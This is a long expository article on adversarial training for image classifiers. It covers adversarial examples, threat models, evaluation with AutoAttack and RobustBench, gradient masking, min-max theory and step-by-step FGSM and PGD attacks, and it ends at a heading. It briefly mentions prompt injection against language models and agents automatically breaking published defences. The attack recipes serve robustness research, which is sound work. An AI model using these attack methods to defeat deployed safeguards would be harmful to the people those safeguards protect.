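# Adversarial training and its limits

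## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training makes machine-learning models harder to fool by altering training inputs to make the model fail, then training the model to handle those altered inputs correctly. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, because tiny changes to a picture can make an otherwise accurate network name the wrong object, and it is still the main empirical defence there. Since 2025, AI companies have also used versions of it on language models to counter prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not authorize. Judging whether adversarial training works requires careful measurement. For years the measurements were poor, and many defences that scored well in their own papers failed when someone else attacked them.

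### How a classifier learns, and how to fool it

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. It takes the pixel values of an image, x, and returns a score, called a logit, for each class. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_y, where y is the correct class. The loss is near zero when the classifier gives the correct class a probability near 1, and it grows as that probability shrinks. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. Gradient descent repeats this step many thousands of times.

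The gradient of the loss can also be taken with respect to the pixels, with the weights held fixed, and it then shows how to edit an image to raise the loss. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that would make a network assign the picture x + r to a chosen wrong class. They couldn't find the exact smallest change in practice, so they minimized a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss on the wrong class, and searched for the smallest weight on size that still produced the error. The search succeeded for every image they tried, on every network they studied, with changes that people could hardly see. In one set of unrelated photographs, a well-known network labelled every altered picture "ostrich". They called the altered pictures adversarial examples, and the term now covers any input that someone has altered,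 usually slightly, to make a model get it wrong.

Random noise harms a classifier's accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so heavy that the digits were barely readable, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large brought accuracy to 0%. Adversarial examples built against one small network also caused a 20.3% error rate in a network of a different size, while larger random noise caused no errors in that second network.

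*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial examples to networks behaving too much like linear functions, whereas early explanations attributed them to nonlinearity and overfitting. In a weighted sum, shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With thousands of pixels, shifts too small to see add up to a large change in the sum. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single-step attack, follows directly from this argument.

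### Threat models and budgets

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of which changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows. For images, the threat model usually caps the perturbation δ, the difference between the altered and original images, at a budget ε in some norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of δ, √(Σ δᵢ²).

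The most common budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files typically store each pixel's red, green and blue brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and classifiers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, the attacker can therefore change every value in the image at once, each by at most 8 of the original steps. For example, a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

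Three datasets recur in this work. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of pictures in 100 classes. The standard form of ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks usually take them at around 224 by 224 pixels. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 on the two CIFAR sets and 4/255 on ImageNet, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on the CIFAR sets. The two norms allow quite different attacks. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR picture by a little over 2 steps out of 255 each, or change a single value by 127 steps.

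These budgets are conventions that researchers chose so that a picture's true label stays the same anywhere within them, which makes every changed prediction an error. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that robustness to such small perturbations is necessary but not sufficient, since a real attacker doesn't have to stay within an ℓ∞ ball.

A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, which *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) lists as the architecture, parameters, defence mechanism, loss function and gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, or build adversarial examples against another network and hope that they transfer. Researchers normally test defences in the white-box setting because they don't think a defence should rely on keeping the model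 secret.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and what an attack can prove

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is, ideally, the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. For example, an ordinarily trained network in the documentation of the *RobustBench* software by Croce and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 94.78% on CIFAR-10 but a robust accuracy of 0.00% with a budget of 8/255.

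Nobody can compute the exact robust accuracy of a network of useful size. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general. Researchers instead attack the network and count the inputs it still classifies correctly. An error proves that the input is not robust, but an input without one may have survived only because the attack was too weak. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a better attack can only lower it. In a demonstration on 50 CIFAR-10 images in the *RobustBench* documentation, one robust model scored 58% under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes several small gradient steps and returns to the allowed set after each. A stronger variant lowered its accuracy to 54% on the same images, and a second variant, run on the images that survived, lowered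 it to 52%.

A robust accuracy figure means little unless the attack is named. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), the paper by Madry and colleagues that popularized the term used it for accuracy under PGD with a fixed step size, a test whose result depends heavily on the settings.

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within a given radius changes the prediction on a given input. The share of inputs with a certificate is a lower bound, often a very pessimistic one, on the share that are actually robust at that radius. Certified training fits a network so that these proofs succeed on as many inputs as possible. Input purification tries to remove the perturbation before the classifier receives the picture, for instance with an image-generating model. Attack detection looks for signs of tampering and rejects suspicious inputs. Adversarial training changes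 the classifier's own weights and comes with no proof, so the evidence for it depends on the quality of the attacks that people have run against it.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Most attacks follow gradients, so a defence can hinder them by distorting the gradients without removing the model's errors. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines this gradient masking as a mismatch between the local gradient and the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. It can happen unintentionally. For example, multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 leaves every prediction the same, but the probability of the correct class, p_y, rounds to 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found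 a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem. A strong attack on the cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%. The same kind of attack on a loss that ignores the scale of the logits reduced it to 41.16%.

With healthy gradients, white-box attacks succeed more often than black-box ones, multi-step attacks succeed more often than single-step ones, and an attack with an unlimited budget drives accuracy to zero, since it can replace the whole image. Exceptions to this pattern are warning signs of masked gradients. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), on classifiers for scanned ballots, describes a network that kept 16% accuracy under an attack that could change every pixel by up to 255, the full range of pixel values. Adversarial training can also produce masked gradients. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that training with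 TRADES, a widely used loss that penalizes predictions for changing under attack, sometimes masked gradients and sometimes did not, even when runs differed only in their random seeds.

The remedy is an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. For example, the attacker might average the gradients if the defence is random, or change the loss if it has gone flat. This takes skill and time, and researchers are not always the best attackers of their own work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested language-model agents on this task. One agent broke 75% of textbook-style defences but only 13% of those in real research code, while a stronger model broke 21% of the latter. These were models from March 2025, so the figures are best read as a lower bound on what agents can do now.

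### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein wanted a test that needed no tuning by an expert. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order, each on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break:

1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD starts with large steps and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.
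2. Auto-PGD on the "difference of logits ratio". In its basic form this is −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎), where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Scaling all the logits cancels out, which defeats the masking described above. AutoAttack uses a version that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, again with nine target classes.
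4. Square Attack, a black-box random search with 5,000 queries per image and no use of gradients.

The variety matters because a single attack can fail badly on particular models. When Croce and Hein applied the set to 49 published models without random components, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in every case but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. One CIFAR-10 model fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. The adversarially trained model of Madry and colleagues fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, and the most robust defences in the comparison were variations on that method. These results are a large part of why adversarial training is well regarded. The AutoAttack paper proposes the set as a minimum test for new defences and does not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

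RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. It ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy, separately for each dataset and norm, and its maintainers rerun AutoAttack themselves instead of accepting authors' numbers. It also lists any lower figure obtained with another attack. To qualify, a model must have generally non-zero gradients, give the same output each time for the same input, and run no optimization loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often only obstruct the standard attacks, and no standard test works well for all of them. Purification with a randomized image generator breaks the rule about consistent outputs, and the caution looks justified. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, Kassis and colleagues found that faulty gradients and single trials had inflated the reported robustness of such systems.

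AutoAttack can miss many adversarial examples even within the rules. One model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4% scored 18.50% under AutoAttack, and Croce and colleagues lowered that to 7.40% by restarting Square Attack 30 times. The software now prints a warning when Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, because a black-box attack should find little that they missed.

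### How far to trust the scores

AutoAttack dates from 2020, and defences have had years to adapt to it. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) made the most direct check of whether it is still reliable. They assembled rival sets of attacks that search for the smallest harmful perturbation, chose the mix on 17 robust models and tested it on 13 others. In the ℓ∞ norm at the standard budgets, AutoAttack found robust accuracies 0.2 points lower on average than the rival set did, so it was slightly more accurate. In the ℓ2 norm, the rival set found robust accuracies 1.5 points lower on average. Most of that difference comes from ImageNet, where the gap averages 2.9 points over five models, against 0.7 points over the eight CIFAR-10 models. Published ℓ∞ scores on CIFAR-10, by far the most common kind, can therefore stand, but only for models like those tested, because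 the rival attacks all use gradients and would miss errors hidden by gradient masking.

Rankings are less stable than scores. A model that leads at one perturbation budget can trail at a larger one. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 models moved at least five places in the ranking. A lead of a point or two at 8/255 therefore doesn't establish that a model is more robust at other budgets.

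An attack's strength also depends on its implementation. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attack implementations by how close each came to the best perturbations that any of them found. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one public library and 26% in another, because of details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. An evaluation can therefore be weak even when it uses the right attack.

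Another criticism of robust accuracy is that it is an average, so a score of 60% doesn't indicate how small a change would flip the most vulnerable of the remaining 40% of images. Jung and Szyller took training images near a decision boundary, gave them the most likely wrong label, and adversarially trained a network with these planted images making up 1% of the data. Perturbations within 8/255 then restored the true label on 91.10% of the planted images that the network had learned, while a standard attack succeeded on 36.82% of ordinary images. The comparison is a little unfair, since a mislabelled picture of a cat still looks like a cat and its true label should be easy to restore.

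## Training for the worst case as a min-max problem

Ordinary training chooses the weights that minimize the average loss on unaltered examples. Adversarial training swaps the loss on each example for the highest loss that an attacker could cause there within the threat model. The objective is

min_θ E_{(x,y)∼D} [ max_{δ∈S} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here θ is the network's weights and f_θ is the classifier with those weights. Each image x has a correct label y, D is the distribution of such pairs, and E is the average over D, which training approximates with an average over the training set. S is the set of allowed perturbations, for example every δ with no entry larger than 8/255 in absolute value, and L is a loss such as cross-entropy. The maximization is inside the average, so the attacker can choose a different δ for each image. White-box attacks on a trained model try to solve the same maximization.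 During training, the outer minimization adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the perturbed images the attack finds.

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald studied decisions that minimize the maximum risk. Robust optimization, the branch of mathematics that plans for the worst allowed values of uncertain quantities, grew out of that idea. In 2015, Huang and colleagues and Shaham and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem, but with one-step attacks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained against PGD and reported that the problem was tractable in practice. Their paper made the min-max formulation the standard way to think about robust deep networks.

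Their formula also covers both attacks and defences. FGSM approximates the inner maximization crudely in one step, PGD approximates it better, and training against either attempts the same outer minimization. A low value of the objective would guarantee robustness, because an image whose loss is low for every δ in S has no adversarial examples in S. In practice, attacks can't provide this guarantee because they find only a lower bound on the true maximum. The training loss can therefore underestimate the worst-case loss, for the same reason that measured robust accuracy can be too high. Even the lowest loss a network can reach may still be high. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks ended up predicting one fixed class for every image.

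### A linear classifier, where the worst case has a formula

A linear classifier for two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, predicts the sign of the weighted sum wᵀx = Σ wᵢxᵢ. Its margin on an example is y·wᵀx, which is positive when the prediction is right. By the same weighted-sum argument that led to FGSM, the worst perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of ε is δ = −yε·sign(w), which lowers the margin by ε Σ|wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁.

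With w = (1, −2, 0.5), ε = 0.1 and an example with y = +1, the worst perturbation is (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1), which changes the weighted sum by −0.1 − 0.2 − 0.05 = −0.35. An example with a margin of 0.8 is still classified correctly, with a margin of 0.45, while an example with a margin of 0.3 drops to −0.05 and is misclassified. The worst perturbation reduces the margin by 0.35 for every example.

The maximization therefore drops out of the objective. With the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), adversarial training of a linear classifier is an ordinary minimization of E[max(0, 1 − y·wᵀx + ε‖w‖₁)]. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, analyzed how this affects features that are independent of each other given the label. Suppose a feature has the average value yμ, with μ positive. A positive weight wᵢ adds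 wᵢμ to the average margin, and the attack subtracts wᵢε. If μ is below ε, the net effect is negative, so the solution gives the feature a weight of zero, even if many such features together would classify clean data almost perfectly.

### Danskin's theorem

Deep networks have no such formula, so training has to work with a perturbation that a search has found. It isn't obvious how to take the gradient of a maximum, because the worst perturbation itself changes when the weights do. A theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s solves this under certain conditions. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one example and φ(θ) for its maximum over δ in S. Suppose that S is compact (for perturbations of an image, closed and bounded), that g is differentiable in θ, and that this gradient is continuous in θ and δ together. The slope of φ in a direction h is then

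φ′(θ; h) = max_{δ∈S*(θ)} hᵀ∇_θ g(θ, δ),

where S*(θ) is the set of all worst perturbations at θ. If there is only one, δ*, then φ has an ordinary gradient, and it equals ∇_θ g(θ, δ*).

If the maximizer is unique, training can thus find δ*, hold it fixed, and take the usual gradient step as if x + δ* were a normal training image, without differentiating through the search. Adversarial training does this, but deep networks violate the theorem's conditions. The ReLU, a common component, replaces negative values with zero, which creates kinks where the gradient is discontinuous. Mądry and colleagues consider this harmless because the kinks have measure zero, so training should almost never land on one. The search also finds local maxima at best, so the theorem does not strictly apply, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out. Mądry and colleagues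 argue that a local maximum is a global one within some smaller set S′, so the step still makes progress against an attacker confined to S′.

Ties between worst perturbations cause more trouble. Mądry and colleagues drew a corollary from the theorem that stepping against the gradient at any one worst perturbation lowers φ, provided the gradient is not zero and the step is small enough. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that the corollary is false. The corollary's proof shows that φ rises along the gradient. At a smooth point φ would then fall in the opposite direction, but at a tie φ can have a kink and rise both ways. Cevher gives an example in the talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, using g(θ, δ) = θδ with δ between −1 and 1. The maximum over δ is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a worst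 perturbation, and choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, yet stepping against that gradient, to the left, raises |θ|.

That example is already at its minimum, where no direction lowers the loss, but the same failure can happen where the loss can still be reduced. Suppose two perturbations tie for the highest loss, with gradients (1, 2) and (1, −1). A small step along (−1, −2), against the first gradient, lowers the first perturbation's loss but raises the second's, because (1, −1)·(−1, −2) = +1. The maximum therefore rises, even though a small step along (−1, 0) would have lowered both losses.

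This matters more because the loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights. If it were, the gradient at any maximizer would be a valid subgradient, and methods that follow subgradients converge even though single steps can raise the loss. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) relies on this subgradient property for its proofs about simpler models. Near-ties also seem to be common. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, though the maxima were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set. Exact ties may be rare, but a step of ordinary size can easily cross a nearby kink.

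One repair, based on the formula for φ′, is to choose the direction whose highest slope over all the worst perturbations is lowest. Latorre and colleagues built a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction, on a corrected reading of the theorem. On CIFAR-10 it gained robustness faster than PGD training in the early stages and was more stable. Plain PGD training still did better on networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalization, a common layer that rescales activations. They write that current theory cannot explain why. The case for the standard method is therefore mainly empirical. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss on adversarial training examples fell steadily during training.

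### Distributionally robust optimization

An attacker who alters images is one reason why the data a model meets may differ from its training data. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) covers many others by minimizing the worst average loss over a whole set 𝒫 of distributions:

min_θ sup_{P∈𝒫} E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)].

Z is a complete example, image and label, ℓ is the loss on it, and sup is the maximum, or the limit that the values approach if they never reach one. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) defines 𝒫 as the set of all distributions within some Wasserstein distance of the original distribution P₀. The Wasserstein distance W_c is the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into the other, where c(z, z₀) is the cost of moving an example from z₀ to z, for instance the squared distance between them.

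A hard limit on this distance is intractable for deep networks, so Sinha and colleagues charge the attacker a price γ for distance instead:

sup_P { E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)] − γW_c(P, P₀) }.

This reduces to a separate problem for each example. W_c is the cost of the cheapest plan for moving the examples, and it enters with a minus sign, so the attacker can choose P and the plan together. The value of a plan is the average of ℓ(θ; z) − γc(z, z₀) over all starting points z₀ and destinations z. Nothing ties the destination of one example to that of another, so the best plan sends each z₀ to the z that makes the difference largest. The penalized problem therefore equals

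E_{P₀}[ sup_z { ℓ(θ; z) − γc(z, z₀) } ],

which is adversarial training with a price on perturbations in place of a budget.

The inner problem is easy to solve when the penalty weight γ is large enough. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes at a rate of at most K, and the penalty is γ times half the squared distance the input moves. When γ exceeds K, the curvature of the penalty outweighs that of the loss, so the loss minus the penalty has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds. Because the worst perturbation is unique, the gradient of the loss at that point with respect to the model's parameters is the true gradient of the robust loss. For a smooth loss and a large enough γ, Sinha and colleagues proved that training converges to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, at the usual rate for non-convex problems. They could also compute an upper bound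 on the worst-case loss.

The result covers only small perturbations, because a high penalty discourages large ones. It also excludes ReLU networks, for which finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard, so Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth replacements for the ReLU. Their training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial training at the time.

An ordinary Wasserstein set limits only the average distance that images move, while the usual threat model limits how far each image moves. With plain distance as the cost and an average budget of 0.1, an attacker may leave 99 images out of 100 alone and move the last one by 10. An attacker who may move every image by up to 0.1 never exceeds that average, so the Wasserstein attacker is strictly more powerful. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021)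 gives a cost that makes the two problems identical. The cost is zero for moving an image up to a distance of ε, and infinite for moving it farther or changing its label. The set 𝒫 then holds exactly the distributions that an attacker can reach by moving each image at most ε.

Other shifts do not alter the images. Suppose a medical classifier has an average loss of 0.2 on scans from one hospital and 1.0 on scans from another, and the first hospital supplied 90% of the data. The overall loss is 0.28. If the second hospital later supplies half the scans, the loss rises to 0.6. Training on perturbed scans does not address this shift, but DRO does if 𝒫 contains reweighted versions of the data, as it does when 𝒫 is defined by an f-divergence such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Around a finite training set, an f-divergence set can only reweight the existing images, so it cannot represent adversarial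 examples.

### The order of play

The min-max objective describes a zero-sum game between a defender, who picks a classifier, and an attacker, who picks perturbations. The defender commits first, and the attacker responds with full knowledge of the classifier, as in the white-box setting. An attacker who had to commit first could do no better and might do worse. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own choice, and if such an equilibrium exists, the order of play makes no difference. Later work uses the same game for self-play between language models, where one model learns to attack another.

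Meunier and colleagues illustrate this with points on a line. Half of the data belongs to class −1 and sits at 0. The other half belongs to class +1 and sits at −1 or 1 with equal probability. The attacker may move each point by at most 1. The defender has two classifiers, one that outputs +1 only to the left of −½ and one that outputs +1 only to the right of ½. Each misclassifies a quarter of the clean data. Under attack, each misclassifies everything, because the attacker can move the class −1 points into the region where the classifier outputs +1 and put the class +1 points outside it.

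If the defender instead flips a coin to choose between the classifiers for each input, the attacker must guess which way to move the points at 0. Half of these attacks fail, so the error rate drops from 1 to ¾. If the attacker always moved those points to the right, the defender could switch to the left-hand classifier and cut the error rate to ½. The attacker therefore has to flip a coin too, and once both players do, neither can gain by changing. This is a mixed equilibrium, one in which the players choose at random. However, the example compares only two classifiers and their mixture. A defender who could answer −1 to every input would have an error rate of ½ under any attack, without randomizing.

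More generally, Meunier and colleagues proved that, for any bounded loss that meets a mild continuity condition, the order of play does not matter when both players can randomize, and some strategies come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) extends the result to a slightly different version of the game. A defender limited to deterministic classifiers may do strictly worse than one who can randomize, although randomizing brings no benefit on clean data.

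Whether deterministic players can reach an equilibrium depends on how attacks are penalized. *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) describes a trivial equilibrium when there is no penalty. With two bell-shaped classes on a line, the attacker pushes every point towards the boundary by the full budget, the best boundary stays where it was, and neither player can improve. The paper then adds a small penalty for each point moved. The attacker now moves only the points that can be pushed just across the boundary. This removes the class +1 points from a strip on their own side, so the few class −1 points there become the majority, and the defender's best response is to relabel the strip. That shifts the boundary, so the attack is no longer optimal. Pinot and colleagues proved that no deterministic equilibrium exists in this game, or in a variant that penalizes the distance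 moved, and that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture does better in the worst case.

Measured gains from randomizing vary widely. Pinot and colleagues reported 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an adaptive PGD attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training. Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four networks and gained somewhat more than 1 percentage point under a version of Auto-PGD that they adapted to mixtures. Training two networks this way took about four times as long as standard adversarial training. The larger gain deserves caution because random classifiers are hard to attack properly, and RobustBench excludes them. The theory also assumes that the attacker gets one attempt at each input. If an attack works half the time and the defender draws a new classifier for each query, at least one of two attempts succeeds with probability ¾.

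### When taking turns fails

Balcan and colleagues study an attacker who isn't penalized for perturbing the data, as in standard adversarial training. Their game has a deterministic equilibrium, but they proved that the players can fail to reach it when they take turns. The defender uses a linear classifier with the hinge loss and a penalty on large weights. In each round, the attacker perturbs the data as harmfully as possible for the current weights, and the defender then fits the best weights to that fixed, perturbed data.

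Suppose a feature averages 0.01 in class +1 and −0.01 in class −1, and the attacker can change it by up to 0.02. If the model gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker lowers its class +1 average from 0.01 to −0.01. The best fit to the shifted data gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then raises the class +1 average to 0.03, and the next fit makes the weight positive again. With enough such weak features and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the weights never converge.

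At the equilibrium, all weak features have a weight of zero, and only one set of weights is stable. Surprisingly, the attacker shifts each weak feature by exactly its average, 0.01 in the example, rather than by the full budget. The feature then carries no signal in either direction, so the defender has nothing to fit.

Balcan and colleagues simulated the game with one strong feature that is right 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak ones. Alternating training produced a classifier with 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Minimizing the closed-form objective for linear classifiers gave 70% clean and robust accuracy, which is the accuracy of the strong feature alone.

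How far this carries over to real training depends on how long the defender trains in each round. In telling handwritten zeros from ones, with a budget of 64/255 and five gradient steps per round, alternating training reached about 20% robust accuracy by round ten, against about 80% for the closed form. With a single step per round, the two methods did about equally well. One extra step lowered alternating training's robust accuracy by 10 points, and two lowered it by almost 20. Danskin's theorem explains the pattern. A single step at a fresh worst perturbation follows the gradient of the true objective, while further steps fit data that the attacker tailored to weights the defender no longer uses. Standard adversarial training of deep networks computes a new attack before each step, so it avoids this failure. Other failures remain possible, and *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023)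 notes that earlier game theory of this kind covers only toy models and static players, not the way deep networks change during training.

### What convergence proofs assume

Convergence proofs for neural networks depend on strong assumptions. Sinha and colleagues assume a smooth loss and a large penalty on perturbations, and even then they show only that training reaches a stationary point, which may not be the best solution. Other proofs assume very wide networks, in which each weight moves so little during training that the network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights. This makes the training problem close to convex.

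In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora give a guarantee that holds for any width and any starting weights, but only for two-layer networks and linearly separable data. CIFAR-10 is not linearly separable, and the networks that people train on it are much deeper.

Mianjy and Arora also change the attack. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error rate, so an attack can raise it without causing any errors. Their inner attack instead maximizes a lower bound on the error rate, which lets them prove that the attack converges. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same problem by giving the attacker and the defender different losses.

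### Every perturbation or most of them

Under the worst-case definition, an image counts as a failure if any perturbation in S causes an error. Probabilistic robustness is the share of random perturbations that the model withstands. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) defines it as the probability that s(X) < 0, where X is a randomly perturbed copy of the image and s(X) is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit. If one perturbation in 10,000 causes an error, the image has a probabilistic robustness of 99.99% but still counts as a failure under the worst-case definition. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents probabilistic robustness as a balance between average and worst-case performance.

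Whether to focus on the average or the worst case depends on where perturbations come from. Camera noise arises independently of the model, so its risk can sensibly be measured by the share of perturbations that cause harm. An attacker searches for the model's weak points and can succeed with changes far smaller than the random noise the model withstands, as Szegedy and colleagues found with handwritten digits.

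Zhang and colleagues derive a training method from a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. The bound amounts to Markov's inequality, and a slightly looser version is easy to compute. When the model errs, some wrong class is at least as probable as the right one, so the right class has a probability of at most ½ and the cross-entropy is at least log 2, about 0.69. The share of perturbations that cause errors is therefore at most the average loss divided by log 2. If the average loss under random noise is 0.05, at least 92.8% of perturbations cause no error.

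Raising this bound is mathematically the same as lowering the average loss under random noise. Zhang and colleagues estimate that average from adversarial samples, and correct for the surplus of harmful ones by weighting each sample in proportion to exp(−c·loss), where c is a constant. With c = 1 and two samples whose losses are 1 and 3, the first gets 88% of the weight and the second gets 12%, whereas the min-max objective would put all the weight on the second. In their experiments, the method consistently raised probabilistic robustness, and adding the weights to PGD training also raised it. These gains are not evidence of better worst-case robustness, because the weighting deliberately gives the least weight to the most harmful perturbations the search finds.

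## How the attack inside training is computed and what it costs

Adversarial training needs a new perturbation for every image in every batch, and finding them takes up most of the computing time. A search with a single gradient step is fast, but it can suddenly stop working partway through training and leave the model with no real robustness. Much of the research on efficient adversarial training is therefore about making fast searches reliable.

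### One step or many

FGSM is the cheapest search. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, it works as follows:

1. Run the image x through the network and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, g = ∇ₓL(f_θ(x), y).
3. Move every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss, x′ = x + ε·sign(g).
4. Clip x′ to the range of valid pixel values.

This would be the worst perturbation if the loss were exactly linear within the budget. PGD relies less on linearity, because it takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

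1. Add random noise between −ε and ε to every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current, perturbed image.
3. Move every value by a step size α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the allowed set. Any value more than ε from its original returns to the nearest allowed value, and all values stay within the valid pixel range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, and train on the final image.

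For example, if a pixel has a red value of 120, a budget of 8 keeps it between 112 and 128. Suppose the step size is 4 and the random start raises the value to 125. If the gradient for this value is positive, the first step moves it to 129, and the projection returns it to 128. Every other value in the image has moved too, so the next gradient may have a different sign here. If it is negative, the second step moves the value to 124. The attack has then changed the original value by +4, whereas FGSM with a positive gradient would have changed it by +8.

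A common setting for a budget of 8/255 is ten steps of 2/255. Together, the steps can cover 20/255, more than the 16/255 width of the allowed range, so the attack can reach any allowed value from any starting point. Much smaller steps would leave some values out of reach, and much larger ones would jump over peaks in the loss.

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used a seven-step attack to train their CIFAR-10 model, which later scored 44.04% under AutoAttack. The method still works well. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained a small network, ResNet-18, with more than twenty methods on the same schedule. Plain PGD training reached 44.33% under AutoAttack. Weight averaging, which uses a running average of the weights as the final model, raised this to 50.49%. Larger networks and generated training images have since raised the record above 70%.

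### Which attack to train against

The attack usually maximizes the cross-entropy loss, but in TRADES, for example, it maximizes the difference between the network's predictions on the clean and perturbed images, so the search doesn't use the label.

More steps approximate the inner maximum better, but the computation grows in proportion to the number of steps. With too few steps, training can collapse. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) found in *Make Some Noise* that this can happen at large perturbation budgets even with two-step PGD, in the same way as with FGSM.

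Training against a stronger attack does not always give a better model. De Jorge and colleagues trained networks with their single-step method at several budgets and tested them at 8/255, using PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. When they raised the training budget from 8/255 to 12/255, robust accuracy rose from 48.12% to 50.23%, but clean accuracy fell from 80.58% to 71.46%. Training at 16/255 gave 46.46% robust and 63.18% clean accuracy, both lower than at 8/255.

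Friendly adversarial training, which Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, deliberately weakens the attack by stopping PGD within a few steps of the first wrong prediction. The network therefore trains on images just past its decision boundary instead of the worst ones PGD could find. PGD still runs all its steps on images it can't get the network to misclassify. The method saves computation and tends to preserve clean accuracy, but it no longer follows the min-max objective, which requires the perturbation with the highest loss rather than any that causes an error.

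### Counting the cost

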